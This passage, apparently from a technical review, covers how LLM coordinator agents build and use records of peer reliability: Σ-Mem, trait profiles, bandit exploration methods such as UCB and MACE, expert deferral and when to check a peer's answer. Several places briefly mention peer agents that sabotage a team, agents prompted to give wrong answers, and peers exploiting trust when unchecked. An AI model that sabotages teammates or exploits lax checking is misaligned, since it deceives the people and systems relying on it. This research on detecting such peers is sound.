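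The last column shows how often swaps would have to occur before the profile did more harm than good. If a fraction f of questions involve a swap, Gemini's accuracy with a profile is 96.7% × (1 − f) + 46.7% × f. This equals 84.4%, its accuracy without history, when f is about 0.25. The profile therefore helps a coordinator whose peers seldom change. In this calculation, swaps are scattered at random, but a real change in a peer would probably last, and the coordinator would keep making the same mistake until it updated the profile.

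Profiles can also make conformity worse. On the adversarial science questions, Gemini 3 Flash got 90.0% right with no peers. When all four peers were wrong, it got 72.5% right if it saw only their answers, and 35.0% if it also saw a profile that named one of them as most trustworthy. The researchers also had the model answer each question by itself first, then included that answer in the second stage. This raised Gemini's score from 35.0% to 55.0% and DeepSeek V3.2's from 45.0% to 65.0%. The precaution is useful, but Gemini would still have done much better by ignoring its peers.

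### A memory made of numbers

Σ-Mem keeps each peer's record as a grid of numbers instead of text. The simplest version has a single number m per peer, which starts at 0. After each task, the update is

m ← γm + ηc,

where c is +1 if the peer was right and −1 if it was wrong. The decay factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the old evidence, and η sets the weight of the new outcome. With invented values of γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, a peer that is right three times and then wrong has these scores:

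1. Right: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 = 0.1
2. Right: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19
3. Right: 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 = 0.271
4. Wrong: 0.9 × 0.271 − 0.1 = 0.144

With these values, the score of a peer with reliability θ settles around 2θ − 1. The score approaches 1 for a peer that is always right and stays near 0 for one that is right half the time. B is right 85% of the time on retrieval, so its score there would settle around 0.7.

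A higher decay factor makes the score steadier but slower to respond. At γ = 0.9, the settled score is about as noisy as a success rate based on 19 outcomes. If a peer that had always been right began to fail every time, its score would turn negative after seven failures. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the settled score is about as noisy as a success rate based on 199 outcomes, but the same peer's score would take 69 failures to turn negative.

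The full version also takes account of what each question is about. The coordinator model converts a question x into a list of numbers φ(x), scaled to have length 1. This list acts as a direction, and similar questions should point in similar directions. Each peer has a matrix M, which the system updates by

M ← γM + ηc φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ.

The peer's score on a new question x′ is φ(x′)ᵀMφ(x′). Each past outcome counts in proportion to the squared cosine of the angle between the vectors for the old and new questions. If the angle is 60 degrees, the cosine is 0.5 and the old outcome gets a quarter of its full weight.

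Σ-Mem therefore uses evidence from one skill to judge another without needing fixed groups of tasks. It also adds up evidence instead of averaging it, so a single note-taking success can no longer produce a perfect phone score. With the values above, one success at 60 degrees raises the score by 0.025, and no number of them can raise it above 0.25. This protection depends on easy and hard tasks having different directions. If an easy phone task and a hard one have nearly the same direction, success on the easy one counts almost in full towards the hard one.

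Feng and colleagues prove that any one outcome has a limited effect on the matrix. It can move each eigenvalue, which measures the matrix's strength along one of its main directions, by at most η from its decayed value. In the one-number version, each outcome adds or subtracts 0.1. A single wrong label therefore does little damage, though even a small change can reverse the order of two peers with similar scores. A biased judge's repeated errors also accumulate, just as correct labels do.

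### Which peers succeed and fail together

A second matrix, G, holds a number for each pair of peers. After each task, Σ-Mem subtracts the team's average label from each peer's label, then multiplies the two results for each pair. Suppose A is right and B and C are wrong. Their labels are 1, −1 and −1, which average −1/3, so the adjusted labels are 4/3, −2/3 and −2/3. The product for B and C is 4/9, which strengthens the link between them. A's product with either B or C is −8/9, which pushes those links towards negative values. Older evidence fades as it does in M.

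If all the peers are right or all are wrong, every adjusted label is zero and the matrix gains no evidence. The matrix therefore can't record failures shared by the whole team, where choosing a different peer wouldn't help.

Σ-Mem uses the links when it estimates which peers are right. A positive link between B and C means that evidence in favour of one also counts in favour of the other, so if both already look credible, the link makes each look more so. This differs from treating their agreement as weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Still, adding the links (G) raised accuracy in 18 of 20 comparisons, by up to 3.1 percentage points, and lowered it by at most 0.3 points in the other two.

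### Three ways to read the memory

The first way, *steering*, changes how the coordinator model processes each answer. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called hidden states. While the coordinator processes a peer's answer, Σ-Mem multiplies that peer's M by φ(x), converts the result to the same size as the hidden states, and adds it to them in the upper half of the model's layers. The system learned this conversion from 2,963 training tasks, while the model's weights stayed fixed. Σ-Mem prompts the coordinator to judge whether to trust the answer, and scores the answer as the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". It combines these scores with the links in G to select a peer.

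Routing is simpler. Σ-Mem calculates φ(x′)ᵀMφ(x′) for each peer and sends the question to the peer with the highest score, before any of them has answered.

In weighted voting, all the peers answer, and each answer's total is the sum of the scores of the peers that gave it. In the late-fee example, the retrieval rates of 45% for A, 85% for B and 50% for C would give scores of about −0.1, 0.7 and 0. The answer of 2%, from A and C, totals −0.1, so B's answer of 1.5% wins with 0.7, even though only one peer gave it.

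### What Σ-Mem achieved

Feng and colleagues used five Qwen models, with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, as coordinators. The peers were three small models, Gemma, Phi and Qwen-Coder. The test had 2,685 tasks in mathematics, retrieval and code.

To change which peer was reliable, the researchers found the best peer on each of nine datasets. They then took the tasks that this peer got right and another peer got wrong, and swapped the two peers' answers and labels on 50%, 70% or 90% of them. The table shows how often the chosen answer was right. The last column gives the results for a simple beta tally with one score per peer and gradual forgetting. The tally used neither the questions nor the answers.

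| Share of tasks swapped | Qwen3-0.6B alone | Qwen3-0.6B with Σ-Mem | Qwen3.5-9B alone | Qwen3.5-9B with Σ-Mem | Beta tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 63.9% | 66.5% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| 50% | 52.9% | 56.4% | 68.9% | 66.0% | 58.2% |
| 70% | 50.5% | 62.7% | 69.7% | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| 90% | 46.2% | 71.1% | 71.0% | 77.0% | 75.2% |

The weakest model gained the most, from 46.2% to 71.1% at the highest swap rate. On its own, it chose Gemma for about two-thirds of the tasks at every swap rate. With Σ-Mem, it chose Gemma for only 81 of the 2,685 tasks at the 90% rate.

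This is less impressive than it looks. The researchers spread the swaps through the whole series of tasks, so the memory had to learn a new but stable pattern rather than recover from a change halfway through. At the 90% rate, Qwen-Coder had the right answer 75.8% of the time. Always choosing Qwen-Coder would have beaten Σ-Mem with four of the five coordinators, and the beta tally learned to do this, which brought it close to 75.8%. Σ-Mem beat the tally most clearly, by 12 to 21 percentage points, when there were no swaps and different peers were best at different kinds of task.

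When Feng and colleagues swapped half of the eligible tasks, Σ-Mem lowered the accuracy of the four larger coordinators by 1.9 to 3.9 points. They attribute this to a history that supported the old and new patterns equally. The record still contained useful evidence, since Qwen-Coder was right 62.9% of the time, compared with 44.7% for Gemma and 43.4% for Phi. But the larger coordinators could already choose a right answer 66% to 69% of the time by reading the answers, and they may have abandoned good judgements because of the record.

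Comparing steering with routing supports this explanation. At the 90% rate, the smallest model reached 76.9% with routing and 71.1% with steering, so letting a weak model read the answers made its choices worse. With the two strongest coordinators, steering beat routing in six of eight comparisons. A coordinator that is bad at judging answers should therefore give the record more weight than one that is good at it.

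On 17,403 questions from six other benchmarks, weighted voting scored 60.9–61.0%, depending on the coordinator, compared with 59.1% for a majority vote and 57.5% for the best single peer. With a sample this large, the improvement is unlikely to be luck, but nearly all of the gain over majority voting came from one benchmark of difficult reasoning tasks. On that benchmark, Gemma was right 28.7% of the time, but the other two peers, which were right 10.7% and 12.8% of the time, often outvoted it. Weighting votes is most useful in cases like this, where bad peers outnumber a good one. On the other benchmarks, weighted voting gained or lost about a point at most.

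### The feedback Σ-Mem needs

In the main experiments, Σ-Mem received a right-or-wrong label for every peer after every task, including peers whose answers the coordinator had rejected. A coordinator that routes each question to a single peer would have far fewer labels.

Feng and colleagues also tested two of the coordinators with less feedback, revealing labels for 5% to 100% of the tasks on the six benchmarks. Accuracy rose with the share of labelled tasks. But each labelled task had labels for all three peers, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the coordinator gets a label only for the peer it chose.

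The design also makes scarce feedback more harmful than necessary, because the memory fades after every task, even an unlabelled one. With γ = 0.9 and one labelled task in twenty, an outcome typically fades to about 12% of its original weight before the next label arrives. Decaying the memory only when a new label arrives would prevent this.

### Putting the numbers in the prompt

Steering requires access to a model's hidden states, which companies selling closed models don't usually provide. A simpler approach is to put each peer's numbers in the prompt and let the model decide how to use them.

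*Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with a formula that learned whom to consult. The formula had lower regret with both models tested. In a further test, saving the formula's memory for later questions changed whom the agents consulted, but the study did not detect any improvement in their final answers. Chu and Huang gave models exact probabilities for a partner's state in 24 scenarios, which corrected some of the models' errors about when to rely on the partner but introduced others.

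These results suggest that code should turn the record into a choice or a weight wherever possible. The language model can then do what code can't, such as checking a trusted peer's answer for obvious mistakes.

### Profiling intentions as well as ability

ECL and Σ-Mem both judge a peer by how likely it is to be right. But a peer may also fail to share what it knows or work against the team, and these problems call for different responses. A coordinator can give an incompetent peer easier work, but it should guard against a hostile peer even if that peer is highly capable.

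In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026) therefore had agents rate each partner on two dimensions from social psychology. *Warmth* covers the partner's apparent intentions: whether it works towards the shared goal, collaborates, is honest, and avoids sabotage. *Competence* covers ability, reliability, adaptability and efficiency. After each interaction, an agent rated its partners from 1 to 7 on all eight traits, with a few sentences of evidence for each. The software then added these profiles to the prompt for the agent's next decision.

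The researchers first tested this with Qwen3-8B in two simple games against scripted opponents. In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but a player whose partner is likely to defect or fail should catch a hare alone. The agent's payoff was 65% away from the best strategy's without profiles and 15% away with them. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can profit by betraying the other, the gap fell from 135% to 78%.

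Profiles also helped in more complicated tasks, but the effect depended on which model wrote them. In Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify hidden enemies, villagers running on GPT-4o-mini won 26% of games without profiles, 32% with profiles written by GPT-4o-mini, and 44% with profiles written by Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini tended to rate everyone as moderately good, so its profiles gave agents little reason to treat partners differently. In a bargaining task, profiles written by GPT-4o-mini lowered the Qwen agents' score from 59.1 to 55.7.

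This comparison is the study's most useful result for anyone writing peer profiles. Both models filled in the same form, so the larger gains probably came from the profiles' content rather than the extra instruction to think about partners. A research-writing task was an exception, with Qwen agents scoring 76.0 with GPT-4o-mini's profiles and 70.0 with their own. A coordinator can at least check whether its profiles differ from one another before relying on them.

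Part of the benefit may have come from extra discussion. In one coding set-up, Qwen agents with profiles used about twice as much text as those without, and the researchers didn't compare teams that used equal amounts. The coordination scores are also less dependable than the Werewolf wins because GPT-4o assigned them.

In the games, a profile written after 25 rounds and then frozen worked about as well as one that the agent kept revising, and it was often still useful when the same opponent played the other game. But agents had instructions to look for dominant patterns and disregard isolated events, which made them slow to notice real changes. When an opponent in the stag hunt switched behaviour after 25 rounds, agents with profiles were worse at recognising its new competence than agents without them, scoring 0.59 compared with 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1.

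Stronger models may gain less from such profiles. In a preliminary test with OpenAI's o3, villagers already won 99% of Werewolf games without profiles, which left almost no room for improvement. In coding, profiles helped o3's teams reach more milestones, but code quality was similar.

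## Choosing whom to consult

Unlike Σ-Mem, a coordinator that consults one peer at a time gets an outcome label only for that peer. It can therefore improve only the profiles of peers it consults, and it may never again consult a good peer that fails early.

Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. The coordinator can *exploit* its record by using the peer that looks best, or *explore* by trying a peer it knows less about. Exploring usually means accepting a worse expected result now, which is worthwhile only if it improves later choices.

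### How one failure can shut out a good peer

Suppose the coordinator tries three peers once each on a new kind of task, and from then on uses whichever has the highest success rate. B would get 75% of these tasks right, and A and C would each get 25%. There is a 25% chance that B fails its first task and a 44% chance that A or C passes, so there is about an 11% chance of both. B's success rate is then zero. The success rate of a peer that has passed once can fall towards 25% but can never reach zero, so the coordinator never goes back to B. Over the next 1,000 tasks, it gets about 250 right instead of the 750 it would get by using B.

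*Multi-Agent LLMs Fail to Explore Each Other* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to prove that always choosing the peer that looks best, known as *greedy* choice, can produce regret that grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

The beta estimate with a uniform prior helps a little. After one failure, B's estimate is 1/3 instead of zero, and A's falls below that after 16 more tasks on average, so the coordinator tries B again. But this works only because A fails so often. If A were right half the time and passed its first task, its estimate would have about a 15% chance of ever falling below 1/3. Otherwise, the coordinator would keep using A and never learn that B was better.

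### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

The upper-confidence rule, or UCB, fixes this by adding a bonus to the record of any peer that the coordinator has rarely tried. A common version gives each peer the score

success rate + c√(ln t / n),

where t is the number of consultations so far, n is the number that went to this peer, and c sets the size of the bonus. The coordinator picks the highest score. As *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains, a peer can have a high score because it has done well or because there is little evidence about it, and either is a good reason to choose it.

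In this example c is 1, B has failed its only task, and A alternates between right and wrong:

| Consultations so far | A's record | A's score | B's record | B's score | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 1 | 1.83 | 0 of 1 | 0.83 | A |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1.24 | 0 of 1 | 1.05 | A |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 1.35 | 0 of 1 | 1.18 | A |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1.13 | 0 of 1 | 1.27 | B |

Even if A had passed every time, B would get its second try after A's ninth success. Because ln t keeps rising, the agent never stops consulting any peer entirely, but it consults bad ones less and less often. With a suitable bonus, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks, which is the best possible rate.

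A coordinator that already keeps a beta curve for each peer can use Thompson sampling instead. It draws one random value from each curve and picks the peer with the highest draw. If A has succeeded on 2 of 4 tasks and B on 0 of 1, B would get the next task 29% of the time.

Exploration isn't always worthwhile. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that greedy choice can beat UCB over a short run when many options are nearly as good as the best, because it settles on a good one while UCB is still testing the rest. If a coordinator had fifty tasks and thirty similar peers, UCB would use thirty of the tasks to try each peer once.

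### When to use a bonus and when to use a penalty

UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty, whereas the cautious score μ − γσ subtracts a penalty for it. In the earlier example, a newcomer competed with a peer that had a long record of 60% success, and subtracting half a standard deviation kept the newcomer from being chosen. Adding half a standard deviation to the newcomer's mean of 0.5 instead gives it a score of 0.64, which is high enough for it to be tried.

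Whether the trial is worthwhile depends on how many tasks follow. Suppose the coordinator tries the newcomer once and keeps using it only if it succeeds. On average, the trial yields 0.1 fewer right answers. Half the time the newcomer succeeds and its estimate rises to 0.67, so the average gain on each later task is half of 0.067, or about 0.033. These gains make up for the initial loss after three more tasks.

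That result doesn't change if every error costs a thousand times as much, because the trial's cost and benefit both grow a thousandfold. But the trial needs more later tasks to break even if an error on the current task would cost more than an error on a later one. If an error would cost $1,000 now and $50 on later tasks, the trial costs $100 and gains $1.67 per later task, so it needs 60 of them to break even.

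A bonus therefore suits frequent, low-stakes tasks, and a penalty suits a task with unusually high stakes. The coordinator can use both on the same record, testing newcomers on low-stakes tasks and ranking peers cautiously when a high-stakes one arrives. The two kinds of task must require the same skills, or a peer that does well on easy work could be wrongly trusted with hard work. If no outcome label will arrive, exploring risks a worse result and teaches the coordinator nothing.

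### LinUCB

LinUCB extends UCB by making each peer's score depend on the task, instead of giving each peer one score for all tasks. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced it to pick stories for Yahoo's front page, where it drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit method that ignored who was reading.

LinUCB describes each possible consultation by a list of numbers x, called features, and assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of them. For each peer it keeps a matrix V, which starts as the identity matrix, and a list b, which starts at zero. After a consultation with reward r, it adds xxᵀ to V and rx to b. A peer's score is

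xᵀV⁻¹b + c√(xᵀV⁻¹x).

The first term predicts the reward, and the second is large when the coordinator has rarely consulted this peer in a similar situation.

Suppose x is (1, 0) for a retrieval task and (0, 1) for mathematics. If B has succeeded in 17 of 20 retrieval tasks, its predicted reward for retrieval is 17/21, or 0.81, and its bonus is c/√21, or 0.22c. If B has never tried mathematics, its predicted reward there is 0 and its bonus is c. An agent using this rule can therefore keep testing B on mathematics after it has stopped testing B on retrieval. When the features of two kinds of task overlap, evidence about one also reduces uncertainty about the other.

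### Whether language models explore unaided

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, a 2024 study, found that single models rarely explored robustly when choosing among unknown options. Choi and colleagues later tested exploration when the options were peers. A model had to pass each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two simulated peers, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each choice, the prompt included both peers' records and a note that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored.

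In 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to send nearly all the questions to one peer, often the worse one. The bandit algorithm UCB mostly favoured the better peer.

This experiment is better evidence of the habit than of the harm it does. A gap of ten percentage points is hard to detect in 50 questions, and a model that always picks the worse peer loses only five right answers on average. Qwen's behaviour was more worrying when one peer was right 10% of the time and the other 50%, because it still often sent nearly every question to the worse peer.

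The paper's October 2026 revision, retitled *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, includes a new test that suggests arithmetic is part of the problem. The share of runs in which the model locked onto one peer fell from 50% to 23.3% when it had the UCB formula, and to zero when it had a calculator.

Choi and colleagues' most striking example of an arbitrary early favourite is weaker than it looks. In a team with three much smaller models, GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 choices on graduate-level science questions. But Qwen was a reasonable choice, because its first answers were right 35% of the time, compared with 28% and 10% for the other two. GPT-5 also had little to gain from consulting any of them. It finished with 65 of 99 questions right, compared with 66 under the researchers' own method and 70 when it consulted peers at random.

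### MACE

That method, MACE (Multi-Agent Contextual Exploration), gives each agent its own LinUCB rule for choosing whom to read. The rule uses nine features, which cover how much a peer's current answer differs from the agent's own and from everyone else's, the peer's past results, and the round of discussion. On right-or-wrong questions, the reward is 1 if the agent goes from wrong to right, 0.5 if it stays right, 0 if it stays wrong, and −0.5 if it goes from right to wrong.

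Two of these design choices limit where a coordinator could use MACE. The reward requires a reference answer, and the features require every peer's current answer before the agent chooses. MACE therefore reduces how much an agent reads, but not how many peers must answer.

In the team with GPT-5, the four agents averaged 54% accuracy on science questions while MACE was learning, compared with 43% when the models chose whom to consult and 47% when the choice was random. In mathematics, the models' own choices beat random ones, 62% to 56%, and MACE reached 65%. But GPT-5's first answers to the science questions were right 61% of the time, so a coordinator that simply used GPT-5 would have done better on those questions than the average agent did under any of the three methods.

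Another experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two passages. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each received one passage, and only two of the ten passages were relevant. The agents had 300 questions to learn from and then 300 more with the learned rules frozen. The table shows how often their final answers exactly matched the reference:

| How agents chose peers | While learning | Rules frozen |
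|---|---|---|
| The model decided | 22.6% | 24.3% |
| MACE without its bonus | 21.0% | 19.3% |
| UCB, no features | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| MACE | 31.3% | 26.9% |

The October version added the two middle rows, which show that the bonus matters a good deal. It also added a test in which the prompt described the peers in plain words instead of numbers. This change barely affected the models' own choices.

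However, the researchers reassigned the passages at random for every question, so no peer was consistently worth consulting, and exploration can't have helped by finding the best one. It more likely helped because agents that read several peers' answers got information from several passages. This would also explain why UCB did worse once its ranking of the peers was frozen.

In the July version, Choi and colleagues stated that the regret of greedy choice grows with how much the peers differ. The October version proves only that regret grows steadily in the constructed case described earlier, with one peer at 75% and the rest at 25%. Their experiments do suggest that exploration matters less when peers are alike. In a team of four stronger OpenAI models, MACE and the models' own choices had similar regret, although MACE's final accuracy was two to four points higher.

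### Learning from peers' ratings instead of known answers

*DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for reference answers by having agents rate each other's work. Ratings from agents with higher reputations count for more, but an agent with a reputation of 0.9 has only 2.2 times the weight of one with 0.1. An agent's reputation rises when its work scores above a threshold and falls when it scores below. The coordinator then picks a team by combining reputation, cost and a UCB bonus.

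With 18 agents to choose from, DRF solved 92.9% of a set of programming problems, compared with 88.3% for the next best system, and 70.5% of a set of logic puzzles, compared with 66.2%. Bad agents were easy to spot in these tests, because all the agents ran on DeepSeek-R1 and the prompt told the low-ability ones to give mostly incorrect answers. Lou and colleagues didn't test DRF without the bonus, so the results don't show how much exploration contributed.

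Two of the formulas need correcting before reuse. The penalty for bad work is proportional to the work's score, so an agent with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.025 for a score of 0.5 but only 0.005 for a score of 0.1, whereas according to the text worse work should bring a larger penalty. The selection formula also adds an agent's cost instead of subtracting it, so it would favour higher-cost agents.

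### Whether saved memory helps

MACE starts with no record of its peers. Chu and colleagues built PeerMem, which saves what MACE learns about each peer and reloads it when the same agents meet again. In their experiment, unlike the MACE experiment, the same agents had the useful information throughout, so there was something useful to save about each peer.

Each run had six agents on the same model and 80 HotpotQA questions. Two agents always held the relevant passages and four held irrelevant ones, but none of them knew who held what. On each question, every agent answered from its own passage and then went through three rounds of choosing an agent (possibly itself), reading its answer and revising. After 40 questions of learning, the agents answered the other 40 under three conditions: with fresh memory, with saved memory, and with the saved records shuffled among the peers. There were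 12 runs for each of two models, with the conditions paired within each run.

The table shows the difference between saved and fresh memory, with 95% intervals. The answer score measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | −7.4% (−12.8 to −2.1) | −6.0% (−11.5 to −0.5) |
| Share of choices that went to another informed agent | +4.88 points (+0.77 to +9.00) | +4.09 points (+1.80 to +6.37) |
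| Final answer score | −1.26 points (−3.15 to +0.62) | +0.23 points (−0.57 to +1.04) |

The study detected no improvement in the answers, but it doesn't rule one out. On Gemma, the interval allows a gain of at most about one point. On Qwen, it is wider and includes a loss of three points. All the runs used the same 80 questions, so the intervals don't account for how results might differ on other questions.

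The drop in regret shows only that agents concentrated on peers with high average rewards. Chu and colleagues calculated regret afterwards, by comparing each choice with the peer that had the highest average reward in the same set of runs. Qwen agents received slightly less reward with saved memory, though the difference could be chance.

Shuffling the records tests whether agents need to remember which peer was which. On Qwen, regret was 7.4% lower with the correct records than with shuffled ones. On Gemma, it was 4.7% lower, but the interval included zero. This was only a partial test, because roughly a third of the records about informed agents were still attached to an informed agent after shuffling.

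In another experiment, with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers gave the relevant passages to two agents that had previously held irrelevant ones. Saved memory then lowered the answer score by 1.50 points (0.20 to 2.79), compared with 0.11 points when roles stayed the same. The difference between those two effects, which the researchers had planned in advance to test, was −1.38 points, with an interval from −3.50 to +0.73, so the experiment doesn't settle whether saved memory lowered the score because it was outdated. Agents with saved memory also chose themselves 5 percentage points more often after the change, possibly because the formerly informed agents had learned to trust their own answers and kept doing so after losing the passages that made them right.

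### From a better peer to a better answer

Consulting a better peer improves the final answer only if several other things happen, and PeerMem's records show how much could be lost at each step. These are the figures for Qwen3-32B:

1. The agent has to choose an informed peer. Saved memory raised the share of such choices by about five points.
2. The peer's answer has to be better than the agent's own. This was true in 18.7% of consultations with fresh memory and 20.9% with saved memory.
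3. The agent has to adopt the better answer. When the two disagreed, agents switched to the peer's answer 27.4% of the time with fresh memory and 25.6% with saved memory.
4. The agent has to ignore peers that are wrong. Counting good and bad revisions together, the average gain per consultation was 2.4 points with fresh memory and 2.1 with saved memory.

Saved memory produced about two more chances to improve per hundred consultations. If agents took a quarter of those chances and gained 50 points each time, the average score would rise by only about 0.3 points per round. The interval for Qwen's answer score extends nearly two points on either side of the estimate, so the study could easily have missed a gain of that size.

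The messages may also have limited the agents' performance. Agents saw only a peer's answer, typically three or four words long, without the passage or any reasoning. A HotpotQA question requires facts from two passages, and each informed agent held only one of them. An agent that received only an answer had no way to combine the two, and little reason to believe a peer that disagreed with it. Having peers send the sentence they relied on would be easy to try.

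### Teams that know their expert

A team can fail to benefit from an expert member even when it knows who the expert is. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. Only some teams learned which member was the expert.

In one task, borrowed from research on human groups, teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. One member, the expert, had the official reasoning about every item. The teams' error was 79% higher than the expert's would have been alone, and 82% higher when they knew who the expert was. In the transcripts, the other members often proposed compromises between the expert's ranking and their own. Teams did worse the more they compromised and better the more they deferred to the expert, though these are only correlations.

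Averaging also explains why larger teams did worse. Suppose the expert correctly ranks an item 13th and everyone else ranks it 5th. The average is 9 in a team of two, 7 in a team of four and 6 in a team of eight.

These ranking tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are old and small. Pappu and colleagues also tested more capable models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The expert there was the model that did best on each question. The last column shows the score for always using that model's answer:

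| Questions | Best single model | Team, expert unknown | Team, expert named | Best model for each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| Short factual questions | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Very hard expert questions | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams struggle more to use their expert than to find it. The moon task fits that conclusion, but the benchmark results are mixed. On the short factual questions, telling teams which member was the expert closed 9 points of the 11.3-point gap between the team and the best possible choice. It also closed most of the gap in mathematics and just over half in science. The paper's largest reported shortfall, 41.1% on the very hard questions, is for teams that did not know their expert,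 compared with 24% for teams that did.

A real coordinator could not name the expert this way, because it would not know which models had answered correctly. Even with good profiles, it would sometimes name the wrong peer, and compromise has an advantage when that happens. When the researchers told one member to sabotage the ranking tasks, the team's results barely suffered, possibly because the others diluted its bad advice just as they diluted good advice. A coordinator that passes on its chosen peer's answer unchanged avoids diluting good advice but loses this protection against bad advice.

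## Deciding when to rely, check or take over

Once a coordinator has a peer's answer, it can use the answer unchanged, check it, or do the work itself. Checking restores some of the protection the coordinator loses by passing on a single peer's answer unchanged. But it takes time or money on every task, including those the peer got right.

### When a check is worth its fee

Let μ be the estimated probability that the peer's answer is right, L the cost of an error, c the fee for a check, and d the share of errors that the check catches. Assume for now that the check never rejects a right answer and that correcting a caught error costs nothing. Relying on the answer has an expected loss of (1 − μ)L. The check removes a share d of that loss, so it pays when

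(1 − μ)dL > c, or equivalently μ < 1 − c/(dL).

If an error costs $10, a check costs $0.50 and the check catches 80% of errors, checking saves money on average when the agent's reliability is below 1 − 0.5/8, or 0.9375. A coordinator that starts from a uniform prior and sees n successes and no failures estimates the reliability at (n + 1)/(n + 2). This estimate equals the threshold after 14 successes and exceeds it after 15, so the coordinator should stop checking after the 15th. If an error costs $100, it should keep checking until the 159th success. If an error costs $1, the threshold is only 0.375, so the coordinator shouldn't check even a new agent, whose estimated reliability is 0.5.

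These counts assume that the coordinator knows for certain how each task turned out. If its only evidence is the check, some of the "successes" are errors that the check missed. The estimated error rate after n clean checks is then about 1.25/(n + 2) instead of 1/(n + 2), so reaching the threshold takes 18 clean checks instead of 14.

### When to take over without checking

Real checks also reject some right answers, and replacing a rejected answer costs something. Suppose the check wrongly rejects 10% of right answers, and the coordinator can always do the task correctly itself for $2. For a peer that is right 90% of the time, the options compare like this:

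| Option | Expected cost | Cheapest when an error costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the answer | 0.1L | less than $10.50 |
| Check, and redo the task if the check rejects the answer | $0.84 + 0.02L | $10.50 to $58 |
| Take over at once | $2 | more than $58 |

The $0.84 is the fee plus the cost of redoing the 17% of answers that the check rejects. The 0.02L comes from errors the check misses. Once an error costs more than $58, missed errors make checking more expensive than taking over.

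*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this pattern is general. The paper covers agents deciding whether to act on a stored fact, such as a customer's address, but the same mathematics applies to a peer's answer. As the harm from an error increases, the best choice moves from acting to checking to declining, although checking is never the best choice if it takes too many resources. If a check is perfect and takes few enough resources, checking remains the best choice however harmful an error would be.

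They also built a gate that applies this reasoning before an agent acts. In simulated tool-using tasks, the gate spent 38% less on checks than a policy of checking everything, and its harm rate was 7.0%, compared with 28.0% for that policy. Task success was almost the same, at 73.9% with the gate and 74.6% with the policy. The gate let through 44% of proposed actions, while the policy let through 63%. Much of the gate's safety therefore came from declining to act.

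*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) shows that finding out whether a tool has got worse doesn't help if the same level of checking is best either way.

### What a check teaches

The rule so far counts only the current task. A check also produces an outcome label, which can improve later decisions.

In the simple example, with an error cost of $10 and no false rejections, the estimated chance of success after 15 known successes is 16/17, or 94.1%. Another check would cost $0.50 and avoid $0.47 of expected loss, so it loses three cents on this task. But it has a 4.7% chance of finding an error, which would lower the estimate to 16/18, or 88.9%. Checking would then save a net $0.39 on each later task. The expected benefit is therefore 1.8 cents per later task (4.7% of $0.39), so the extra check pays for itself if at least two more tasks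 follow.

Checking a peer's work teaches the coordinator more than relying on it only if the coordinator wouldn't otherwise have learned about the errors. If customers report every mistake, the coordinator learns as much by relying on the peer. But when nobody reports mistakes, a coordinator that stops checking also stops learning, so it should keep checking a few tasks chosen at random. Random checks also make it harder for a peer to take advantage of being trusted.

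### Measuring trust by how much agents check

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured how often models in a survival game spent resources to check their teammates. A model that skips a check takes the risk that its teammate is wrong, so this choice is better evidence of trust than anything the model writes about its teammates.

Four agents each hold one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes when someone submits the right four-part password. Agents can't see each other's answers, only who has endorsed an answer to each puzzle. In each round, an agent can pass, volunteer a password, or pay one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it independently. A right password frees every survivor, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. Agents that escape score the coins they have left, and dead agents score zero.

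Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth, D, followed a script that made it right or wrong on a fixed schedule. The others were not told when D was wrong and had to infer it from conflicting answers to D's puzzle or from a volunteer's death.

Some models check much more than others whatever their teammates do. Chen therefore compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. The study used at least 50 games per model without memory, five runs per model in which D was always right, and ten runs of eleven games for each schedule of failures. The table shows the average number of checks per game, leaving out games in which D was wrong:

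| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Reduction | Memory, D wrong in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% | 2.11 |
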